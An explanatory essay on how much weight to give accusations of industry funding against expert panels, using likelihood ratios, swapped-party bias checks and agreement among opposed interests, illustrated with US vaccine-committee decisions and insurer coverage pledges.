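An accusation of industry influence is weak evidence by itself. If one expert panel in ten is compromised, and opponents accuse 90% of the compromised panels and 60% of the sound ones, an accusation raises the chance that a panel is compromised only from 10% to 14%. Before reducing its trust any further, an AI should ask for details, such as who paid whom, how much, when and for what. Asking what Kennedy's 97% was a percentage of would have shown that the figure didn't support his accusation.

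Anyone weighing an accusation of industry funding should also ask the same questions about the accuser. One way to check for bias is to swap the parties and see whether the answer changes. If a past fee from Merck would count against a committee member, a past fee from people suing Merck should count about as much. The answers may still justify discounting one side more than the other, because a company that designs a trial and owns the data has far more control over the result than a lawyer who pays a witness for a few days' work. Finding that one person on either side has a sponsor also does not cancel out a large body of independent research.

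Agreement between parties whose interests conflict is especially valuable because no single interest explains it. Suppose a rival company's studies report a product safe 70% of the time when it is safe and only 5% of the time when it is harmful. Its report of safety would then have a likelihood ratio of 14, about three times that of an independent study with a ratio of 4.5. The same reasoning gives weight to the decision of Kennedy's new committee, at its first meeting, to reaffirm yearly flu vaccination for nearly everyone aged six months and over. Health insurers are another useful check because they pay for both vaccines and treatment of the diseases. Their American trade association said in September 2025 that its members would keep covering every vaccine that was on the list at the start of that month, through the end of 2026. It may have done so partly to avoid bad publicity.

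Opposed parties can still make the same mistake if they rely on the same data or if hardly any data exist, as with leaded gasoline in 1925.
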